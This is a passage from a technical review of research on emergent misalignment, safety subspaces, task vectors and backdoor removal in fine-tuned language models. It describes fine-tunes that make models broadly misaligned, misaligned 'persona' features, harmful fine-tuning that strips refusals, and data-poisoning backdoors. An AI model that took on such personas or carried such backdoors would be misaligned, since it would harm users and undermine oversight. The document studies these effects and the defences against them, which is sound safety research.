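The low overlap between the generation and refusal weights partly follows from the method. The generation weights have the most negative scores on a set of harmful answers, and the refusal weights have the most positive scores on the same kind of data. If the data are the same, no weight can be in both groups, however closely the two abilities interact. The changes in behaviour are therefore better evidence of separation than the lists of weights. Orgad and colleagues also note that deleting the weights for one ability can affect another even when their sets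 barely overlap.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

If a narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment that comes with it depended on different parts of an update, someone could remove the misalignment and keep the narrow behaviour.

In 2025, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with an unusually simple update. They trained nine rank-one LoRA adapters, each on an MLP output matrix in a different layer, using bad medical advice. For an input x, each adapter adds

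(a · x) b

to the residual stream. The strength a · x is a single number, so nine numbers describe what the whole update does at each token.

The researchers sorted the model's answers by whether they were medical and whether they were misaligned, then trained simple classifiers to distinguish pairs of these groups from the nine numbers alone. The classifiers were right 60–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between groups of equal size. To reduce noise, the researchers repeated this using only the tokens on which fine-tuning had changed the model most. Two adapters accounted for nearly all the difference between medical and non-medical misaligned answers. Six adapters helped distinguish misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects.

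This suggests that two adapters produce the medical misalignment and six produce the general kind, but classifiers only show what information the adapters carry. The researchers therefore also steered the model with subsets of the adapters, and the effects supported the same division. The narrow and broad misalignment were thus partly separate within the update. However, this was one small update in one model, and the classifiers' modest accuracy suggests that the division is far from complete.

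The researchers also looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents general misalignment, by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. They then took one such direction from the nine-adapter medical model and removed it from the activations of a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, which cut that model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. The direction therefore carried over to a model trained on a different subject with a much larger update (336 adapters of rank 32).

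The same direction was hard to find in the weights. A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but its vector b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the activation direction at the same layer. This is very low, though above the magnitude of about 0.014 typical for two random vectors in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Removing the activation direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The changes the two vectors caused in later activations were more alike, with a similarity of 0.42. Different weight changes can apparently produce the same misaligned behaviour through their effects on later layers.

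### Why training favours the broad solution

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour produces the broad change. Experts surveyed before the results were known had failed to predict emergent misalignment. The researchers showed that models can represent the narrow behaviour by itself, by adding a KL divergence loss to the training objective. Such a loss penalises departures from a reference model, so it can discourage changes on other subjects while still allowing the model to learn the task.

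They then compared the narrow solution with the general one. The general solution had a lower loss, which they describe as greater efficiency. It was also more stable under perturbation and had more influence on the model's behaviour on text like its pretraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only a lower loss, so it would tend to find the general solution even though the narrow one exists. Part of the reason may be that a narrow solution has to detect the subject as well as change the answer, although the comparison doesn't establish this.

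So narrow and broad misalignment can be separated, but ordinary training doesn't separate them. Developers could add a similar restraint to fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests whether this and other restraints block the broad change while still letting a model learn the narrow one. According to Domingues and colleagues' summary of the evidence, such defences reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it.

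### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing weights before the harmful training began. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with 6,000 examples of each. The procedure for one subject was as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 5,000 examples.
2. Have the fine-tuned model answer the other 1,000 prompts.
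3. Use these answers to select weights with B-TAP, and delete them from the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and test it.

The researchers deleted at most 0.01% of the weights. Emergent misalignment fell in all three models and for all three subjects, while deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect. The results within a subject somewhat overstate the reduction, because the researchers chose the pruning settings that gave the least misalignment after training on that subject. Pruning with one subject and fine-tuning on another is a better test, and misalignment also fell in most of those cases.

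The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. A judge rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the models showed it in their answers to the 1,000 prompts that had guided the pruning. Before fine-tuning, the original models scored no more than 0.54. Afterwards, pruned and unpruned models scored similarly high. This is surprising because the researchers had used narrow bad advice to choose which weights to delete, so we might expect the deletion to prevent the narrow behaviour. Fine-tuning must have relied on other weights that could support the behaviour without spreading it as widely.

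As mentioned earlier, deleting the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Removing a model's ability to comply with harmful requests evidently doesn't prevent it from giving harmful answers to innocent questions, even though both might count as "harmfulness" on a benchmark.

Pruning had some drawbacks. For instance, removing the weights selected using the extreme sports data substantially reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding ability. The pruned models may also have kept some misalignment that the tests missed, because the tests used the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that, after other interventions, a model can pass those questions and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data.

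### One misalignment or several?

Several of these results suggest that different kinds of bad training data strengthen the same thing inside the model. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many, to find a candidate in GPT-4o. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than on correct ones.

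The feature that stood out responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent or ended abruptly. Subtracting the direction from the activations of a model trained on insecure code almost completely suppressed its misalignment. Because the autoencoder learned the feature from the base model, fine-tuning probably strengthened something already present, as Nadaf's experiment with speaker directions also suggests.

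But the same steering worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information, so this feature can't account for all of the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on this research, describes several persona features, of which a "toxic persona" controls misalignment most strongly. These results are compatible with a large shared component and smaller ones that depend on the data.

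An unreviewed draft posted on a forum argues instead for several independent mechanisms. It compares activation directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions from two models trained separately on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.75. Models trained on profanity or malicious answers formed a looser third group (0.41). The average medical direction was about 100° from the average direction for profanity and malice; unrelated directions would be 90° apart.

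These angles are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The draft derives its directions from the difference between activations on harmful and neutral prompts, so they may partly reflect how a model represents the prompt rather than how it misbehaves. The Qwen study compared aligned and misaligned answers, which is closer to the behaviour itself. Its rank-one adapter also shows that two nearly perpendicular directions can cause the same behaviour through later layers. In the draft's steering tests, directions from the profanity and malice models had 57–64% of their original effect on the models trained on bad advice, which would be unexpected if the mechanisms were fully independent. Directions from the bad-advice models had only 12–15% of their original effect on the profanity and malice models, so the models don't seem interchangeable either.

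The evidence for a shared component is stronger, because it includes interventions that carry over from one fine-tuned model to another. Soligo and colleagues report that different fine-tuned models converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, and Orgad and colleagues found that the effects of pruning carried over from one subject to another. However, Soligo and colleagues' study and the pruning experiments used the same kinds of training data (medical, financial and sports advice), so they show little about how far the shared component extends. Profanity might well be different, since a model can swear and still give helpful answers.

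The choice of test may also make misalignment look more unified than it is. The Qwen study and the pruning experiments both measured success mainly with the eight standard questions, which predict general hostility to humans well but deception and sycophancy poorly. Removing a direction could bring the rate of misaligned answers to these questions close to zero and still leave the model just as deceptive as before. Removing the shared direction and then measuring all eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues studied would show which of them depend on it.

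## Does safety have its own directions in weight space?

Developers who fine-tune an aligned model want it to learn a new task and still refuse harmful requests. This would be easier if safety depended on a few known directions in weight space, because developers could check each update against those directions and correct it. Several defences use this idea, and most derive the directions from the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base model.

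### Projecting an update

*Safe LoRA* (2024) computes this difference for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned model can be the base model or a chat model that lost its safeguards through harmful fine-tuning. The two gave nearly the same results, so the base model is the default. The assumption is that training made the model safe by moving its weights along the directions in V, so an update confined to those directions should leave safety intact.

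The usual way to confine an update starts with singular value decomposition, which gives the k strongest output directions of V. If these are the columns of a matrix U, the projected update is

PΔW, where P = UUᵀ

For example, suppose a matrix has two rows and one column, and V = (3, 4). V has length 5, so its only direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new update of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction. Its projection is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the defence discards the remainder, (0.8, −0.6).

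Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update with its projection only if the similarity between the two is below a threshold, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain. In the example the cosine similarity is 2/√5, or 0.89, so the update would be replaced at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.8. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned this threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to Llama and Qwen models.

The update (−3, −4) undoes alignment and restores the base model. It lies along V, so projection leaves it unchanged, and its similarity of 1 passes every threshold. A subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so projecting onto it can't distinguish an update that strengthens alignment from one that reverses it. The defence works only if harmful updates lie mostly outside the subspace.

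*AsFT* (2025) reports that the part of an update perpendicular to the alignment direction closely matches the harmful direction, and it penalises that part during training. But in a space with billions of dimensions, nearly everything a model could learn is perpendicular to any one direction, including most of what a harmless task requires. *CSULoRA* (2026) responds to this problem by keeping the part of an update inside the alignment subspace and only shrinking the rest. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) compares an update with its projection onto the subspace to check whether alignment is preserved, on the reasoning that the two should then differ little.

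Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA independently and got mixed results. They chose the most accurate checkpoint for each method, then compared the rates of harmful answers. After maths training, Safe LoRA cut the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. After training on science questions, the same model gave more harmful answers with Safe LoRA than without it (6.7% against 3.6%) and was four points less accurate. Safe LoRA also made Qwen3-8B worse on both measures after science training, but it improved Qwen3-4B on both after maths training. If V isolated safety, we would expect a more consistent benefit.

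### Are the alignment directions specific to safety?

The most direct test of the assumption comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the alignment update for each model, which is the aligned weights minus the base weights.
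2. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems (useful data), on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data.
3. Project the new update onto the k strongest output directions of the alignment update, or remove those directions from it.
4. Add the result to the aligned model and test it.

They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K. For harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and they took the average.

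Two controls show whether the strongest alignment directions are special. One replaces them with k directions drawn at random from the same alignment update, and the other takes k directions from a random matrix. The researchers also measured how much of the new update each projection keeps:

energy kept = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

This share grew in proportion to k and was about the same for all three kinds of subspace, whether the data were useful or harmful. Harmful updates therefore neither avoid nor favour the alignment directions, whereas Safe LoRA depends on harmful updates avoiding them.

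The model learned different things depending on which directions the projection kept. The next table gives results for half the directions, where the random half is the first control. Accuracy is measured on models trained on maths, and harmfulness on models trained on harmful answers.

| Model | Accuracy before → after full update | Strongest half | Random half | Harmfulness before → after full update | Strongest half | Random half |
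|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In every model, the strongest alignment directions carried more of both the useful and the harmful learning than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions have no special connection with safety.

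The two effects may not be equal. Averaged over the five models, the strongest half preserved 47% of the gain in accuracy and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random half preserved 33% and 32%. The accuracy gains are small and rounded to two decimal places, so the difference between the two effects is uncertain. But if the alignment directions favour one kind of learning, it appears to be the harmful kind, whereas a defence based on keeping those directions requires the opposite.

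Training on the mixture gave less consistent results. In Llama 2 7B, harmfulness was 2.15 with the strongest half of the directions and 2.09 with the random half, and accuracy was 0.25 and 0.26. In Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness was 1.60 and 1.46, again with almost equal accuracy. Removing the alignment directions instead of keeping them lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. Removing the strongest directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Restricting the projection to a single layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't separate the drop in harmfulness from the drop in accuracy either.

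An alignment update contains everything that chat training teaches, including how to follow instructions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also built a subspace intended to contain only safety. They fine-tuned base models on safe answers and took the difference in weights. The pattern was much the same, but the safety tuning lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary chat version. This weakens the test, because the subspace may have missed most of what makes the chat model safe. They found the same pattern in a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they safety-tuned with DPO.

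They also asked whether safety might have directions outside these candidates. For two updates, they took the strongest output directions that hold a given share of the energy, as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in the two subspaces. Identical subspaces score 1, perpendicular ones score 0, and random ones score about max(k₁, k₂)/d on average, where d is the number of rows in the matrix. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both use it, in opposite ways. The alignment and harmful updates overlapped more than chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped even more. With the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update.

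This comparison can't rule out a small safety component. The useful and harmful updates start from the same weights and use the same short training procedure, and Altaf's experiments suggest that such shared conditions account for most of an update's shape. The effect of these conditions could mask a few directions that only alignment and harmful training share.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the main directions of safety updates with those of the model's own weights. The similarity is typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, and the paper takes this as evidence that LoRA builds a nearly separate safety subspace. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also finds less overlap with LoRA, but describes the difference as slight. Neither result contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues, because a safety update can be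 perpendicular to the strongest directions of the original weights and still share directions with a maths update. Directions in a high-dimensional space are also often nearly perpendicular by chance. The first paper's similarity score is the largest value in an 8 × 8 table of cosines, and two random sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically score about 0.04.

### The geometry of refusal gradients

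Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) claim in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety does occupy a compact subspace. Their evidence comes from gradients rather than completed updates. They compute the safety gradient from harmful requests paired with refusals, and the utility gradients from maths and code examples. They make three claims about these gradients.

Their first claim is that safety gradients have low rank. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten strongest directions held 85% of the safety gradient's energy, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The contrast was similar in Mistral and Qwen models. Their second claim is that safety and utility gradients conflict. In the Llama model, the cosine similarity between them was strongly negative for harmful training data. For maths and code, it moved around zero during training and was often negative. Their third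 claim is that one example is enough to find the main safety directions, because its gradient had an overlap of more than 0.8 with the gradient of a whole batch.

The low rank may have more to do with refusals than with safety. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token. Refusals are short and use similar words, so their terms should point in similar directions, while solutions to maths problems vary much more. This could also explain why one refusal is such a good substitute for a batch. Comparing refusals with equally uniform harmless answers, such as a fixed greeting, would be a better test. The evidence that safety gradients conflict with those of ordinary tasks is also modest, since a similarity near zero means that they are close to perpendicular. A slightly negative average similarity could still add up over many steps.

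The defence that Zhang and colleagues built on these claims gives stronger evidence than the geometry. At each training step, it computes the task gradient Gᵤ and the gradient from a single refusal. If their inner product is negative, it takes the k strongest output directions of the refusal gradient, U, and trains with

G = Gᵤ − UUᵀGᵤ

Otherwise it leaves the task gradient unchanged. The researchers trained the Llama model on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, then measured how often it complied with malicious requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate from 1.5% to 97.4%, while fine-tuning with the defence lowered it to 0.0%. Maths accuracy was 84.9% without the defence and 84.7% with it. Removing 10 to 20 directions gave the best balance between safety and accuracy, and removing 100 or more noticeably lowered accuracy.

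Some results are better than the explanation predicts. The Mistral model complied with 23.6% of malicious requests before any fine-tuning, and with 1.8% after maths training with the defence. Removing conflicting changes should at best preserve the original rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to task gradients that happen to align with safety, which the method leaves in place. A general increase in refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, would also lower this rate.

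They also prove that the loss on refusals can rise only through second-order effects, which small training steps keep small. The proof assumes that the projected step is perpendicular to the whole safety gradient, but ten directions hold only about 85% of the gradient's energy in the Llama model. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and can bring back some of what the projection removed. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why the experiments succeeded. Nadaf's attempt to block persona directions in the gradient had no effect.

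Safe LoRA keeps only the part of an update that lies inside its "safety subspace", while Zhang and colleagues' defence discards the part inside its own. Both could reduce harm, because Safe LoRA's subspace comes from the whole of chat training and the other comes from the current gradient of a refusal. But the shared name wrongly suggests that the two methods agree about where safety is located.

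### A persona direction in LoRA updates

Emergent misalignment is a narrower target than safety as a whole. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on the 6,000 insecure coding examples, either with a rank-32 LoRA adapter or by training all the weights. The instruct model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 3.4% of the time after LoRA training and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning.

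The researchers then calculated a persona direction, again from the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They measured how strongly each weight update projects onto this direction, relative to a random update of the same size. The table gives the results as multiples of chance, pooled over four training seeds.

| Training | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
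| LoRA, instruct model | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| LoRA, base model | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Full fine-tuning, instruct model | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Full fine-tuning, base model | 1.32 | 1.28 |

With LoRA, training on insecure code put about twice as much of the update along the persona direction as training on secure code. With full fine-tuning, the two kinds of data gave almost the same result, and the update was diffuse. But even the LoRA update lies mostly outside the persona direction. In a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, a random update has about 1/5,120 of its energy along any one output direction. An update with 3.68 times the length of a random one along that direction would have 13.5 times the energy there, still less than 0.3% of the total.

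The comparison also favours LoRA, because Drake and Eberstadt calculated the persona direction from the misaligned LoRA models themselves. A fully fine-tuned model could have become misaligned along a different direction, though its answers show little sign of misalignment. To look for a concentrated part within the full update, they kept only its strongest directions and measured how these changed the model's activations. At every rank they tried, the activations moved slightly away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code had a similar effect, so this movement isn't a response to the insecure code.

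Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses a persona the model already has. In line with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no such trend, with rates of about 2% or less at every rank.

Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Reducing that update to a low rank removed most of the misalignment, which gradually returned as they restored more directions. The training method and the data therefore both affect whether an update concentrates on a misaligned persona, and an update that doesn't can also cause broad misalignment.

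### Why pruning finds more separation

The pruning experiments removed refusal or harmful answers and left most other abilities intact, which seems to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues. The studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Unit | Behaviour | How it separates ordinary abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single weights, or output directions of the weights | refusal | subtracts the weights or directions most important for ordinary answers |
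| Orgad and colleagues | single weights | writing harmful answers, and refusal separately | subtracts the weights most important for ordinary answers |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | strongest output directions of an update | harmfulness after fine-tuning | subtracts nothing, and compares the effect on maths |
| Zhang and colleagues | strongest output directions of a refusal gradient | compliance after fine-tuning | intervenes only when the gradients conflict |

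The findings disagree partly because one analysis concerns individual weights and the other concerns singular directions. The few weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted needn't line up with the strong singular directions of any matrix, so an analysis of those directions could easily miss them. However, all the updates that change only a chosen set of weights also form a linear subspace. If pruning those weights can isolate a behaviour, even imperfectly, then the broad conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable goes too far. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the strongest directions of an alignment update don't separate safety from useful learning.

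The different units can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Wei and colleagues also removed refusal by deleting linear directions. A more important difference is probably that they first excluded the main directions for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues did not filter the alignment directions in this way, so any direction that serves both refusal and maths stayed in. The natural next experiment is to subtract the main maths directions from the alignment subspace and repeat the projections with the same random controls. This would show how much of the overlap comes from how the subspace was constructed, though what remained might be too small to protect anything.

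The two studies also measured different behaviours. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers makes it comply with requests it used to refuse, so the harmfulness score in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments probably reflects mostly lost refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to write harmful answers once refusal is gone is separable. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't measure that ability separately, so the two studies don't disagree about it.

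They also test different things. Pruning shows which weights a finished model needs, while a projection defence depends on predicting which future changes will damage it. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models regained much of the lost ability after brief fine-tuning, so a behaviour can depend on a few weights now even if no fixed subspace protects against its return.

The disagreement between Ponkshe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both trained models on maths mixed with harmful examples and then used projections to reduce the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety improved only with a proportional loss of accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues report almost complete safety with almost no loss. One explanation is that Zhang and colleagues recompute their subspace at every step, so it can follow the model as it changes, while Ponkshe and colleagues fix their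 alignment subspace before training starts. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model can have directions that strongly affect refusal, and reject only the stronger idea of one stable subspace specific to safety. But they also predict that projection defences in general will make models less useful as well as less harmful, and Zhang and colleagues' results contradict that prediction. Removing the same number of random directions at each step, on the same models, would help to show whether the refusal directions are responsible for those results.

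The studies also disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. Zhang and colleagues found that different general-purpose refusals gave nearly identical protection across many kinds of harm, though refusals about one specific kind didn't always protect against others. Li and colleagues found that the weights selected as important for safety varied considerably between datasets. Both findings could be correct if several different sets of weights produce the same few output directions, but nobody has yet measured both effects on the same model and data.

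## Can pieces of an update be added, subtracted or transplanted?

To test whether part of an update is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers have to add that part to a model that lacks the behaviour. They have tried this with whole updates, the difference between two updates, and single matrices copied from one model to another.

### Task vectors

The simplest piece to move is a complete update. Let θ₀ be a model's weights before fine-tuning and θₜ its weights after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is

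τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

A task vector is ΔW for all the matrices at once. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding several task vectors to θ₀ can give one model several skills without joint training, and that subtracting one can make the model forget a skill. A coefficient α sets the strength of each edit.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested adding and subtracting task vectors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image classification tasks. In the smallest of three versions, adding all eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, about three quarters of what separately fine-tuned models reached. Subtracting one task vector cut accuracy on its task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. Both adding and subtracting worked better in the largest version.

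Adding updates together isn't guaranteed to combine their effects, because a network multiplies weights together. For example, a model might output w₁·w₂·x, with both weights starting at 1. If task A adds 1 to w₁ and task B adds 1 to w₂, each update alone raises the output from x to 2x. Applying both raises it to 4x, while adding their separate effects would give 3x.

| Weights | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
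|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | x |
| With task A's update | 2 | 1 | 2x |
| With task B's update | 1 | 2 | 2x |
| With both | 2 | 2 | 4x |

Each update alone adds x to the output, so the combined output would be 3x if the effects were additive. It is 4x because the product of the two changes adds another x. Subtraction has the same problem. Removing task A's update from the combined model lowers the output by 2x, twice what the update added to the original model. Smaller changes interact less. If each task adds only 0.1, the combined output is 1.21x, very close to the additive 1.20x.

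### When task vectors combine

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the condition for success weight disentanglement. It applies to tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as photographs of cars and images of handwritten digits. For two tasks, the combined model f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must give the same output as

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) on inputs from task 1
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) on inputs from task 2
- f(x; θ₀) on all other inputs

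Each task vector may change the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For two tasks, the researchers measured departures from this by finding the share of each task's inputs on which the combined model and that task's single-task model gave different predictions, then adding the two shares. In CLIP, this error was low when the task vectors were scaled by small coefficients and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

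One proposed explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output depends on them almost linearly. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around θ₀ and added the same eight task vectors. Accuracy in the smallest version was only 57.1%, so ordinary task addition must also depend on the nonlinear part of the network. Linearity also wouldn't guarantee disentanglement. The linear approximation of the toy model gives 3x with both updates, but disentanglement requires 2x on task A's inputs.

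Adding task vectors successfully depends heavily on pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned untrained networks separately on the eight tasks, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors together gave a model with only 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that disentanglement arises when a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. Their argument has three steps:

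1. If the output is roughly linear in the weights, adding τ₂ changes the output on an input x by τ₂ · J(x), where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. If task 1 doesn't use a feature, the gradient for that feature's weights is zero on task 1's inputs.
3. Training on task 2 changes only the weights of features that task 2 uses. If the two tasks share no features, every term of τ₂ · J(x) is zero on task 1's inputs.

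The proof is sound for that case, but it relies on the linear approximation that failed to explain CLIP's results. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real tasks often share features. They show that fully separate features would make the corresponding columns of a weight matrix perpendicular, and they find that most columns in CLIP are close to perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the features are separate, because random columns would also be close to perpendicular.

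Liu and colleagues' method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update ΔW to be perpendicular to one another, which also tends to make different task vectors perpendicular. When eight task vectors were added to the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. As a percentage of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, this was a rise from 89% to 100%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. But these figures imply that the separate models' average accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%, so part of the relative gain comes from a lower baseline.

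Perpendicular updates can still interact, as the toy model's updates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do. The reinforcement learning updates that merged badly in Wu and colleagues' experiments were also nearly perpendicular. It is also unclear why pretraining produces disentanglement. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) lists the roles of the pretraining data and the training algorithm among the open questions.

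The definition of weight disentanglement fits some safety behaviours better than others. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, so inputs divide clearly into those with the trigger and those without. Sycophancy or deception can appear in answers to almost any prompt, so there may be no separate set of inputs to confine their effects to. Adding or subtracting a vector for such a trait may still work, but weight disentanglement wouldn't explain why.

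### A vector for a trait

A single task vector contains everything its training data taught, including the subject matter and the style of the answers. Contrastive weight steering tries to cancel these by using two opposite fine-tunes:

1. Ask a model simple questions with an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect its answers. Do the same with an instruction to show the opposite.
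2. Remove the instructions, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, which gives weights θ₊ and θ₋.
3. Subtract one from the other: w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add a multiple of w to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it, to strengthen the trait. Subtract it to weaken the trait.

Since both copies start from θ₀, w is also the difference between their task vectors, τ₊ − τ₋. Changes shared by both fine-tunes cancel out.

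The researchers who developed weight steering compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations instead. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, activation steering was weak. Weight steering had more effect, especially on the content of the answers rather than their tone. When the researchers steered models towards "evil" behaviour, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. It also caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice when models reasoned before answering.

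Another experiment used weight steering to restore a safeguard. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems, which it should never refuse, then tested it on harmful questions written in the same style. They built a refusal vector from only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering made the model refuse the disguised questions, while activation steering built from the same data failed. Mixing refusals from that data into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far.

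These experiments give good evidence that a difference between weights can be enough to produce a trait in new situations. They give weaker evidence about whether the difference affects only that trait, because the researchers measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. The comparison with activation steering depends mainly on one version of that technique, and other versions might do better.

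The same vectors can be used to monitor training. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between an "evil" weight vector and the update from each of several fine-tuning runs, some on data that cause emergent misalignment and others on control data. With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for the runs on harmful data. The method doesn't require finding a prompt that makes the fine-tuned model misbehave. However, the researchers derived some of the "evil" vectors from the emergent misalignment datasets, so those results are weaker evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar kinds of harm. Vectors built from personality questions provide a more independent test.

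The method could miss misalignment that people can't recognise well enough to demonstrate in training examples. It could also miss harmful plans that a model works out while reasoning, if training never strengthened a corresponding trait. Even when the method works, an auditor can't tell from a single similarity score what the model will do.

### Subtracting a backdoor

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used subtraction to remove backdoors from CLIP. An attacker had poisoned 3% of the training data with images that contained a trigger and all had the same wrong label. The trigger was a small patch, a faint layer of noise or a slight warping of the image.

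The defender starts from the backdoored weights θ_b and fine-tunes them further on 2,000 triggered examples, so that the backdoor becomes stronger. The resulting change in the weights estimates a trigger vector, which the defender then subtracts:

θ_clean = θ_b − α(θ_b₊ₜ − θ_b)

θ_b₊ₜ stands for the weights after the extra training. The table gives results for the patch, the hardest of these three triggers to remove. Attack success is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

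| Dataset | Attack success before → after | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 91.4% → 1.3% | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 99.96% → 0.02% | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 93.6% → 2.0% | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% |

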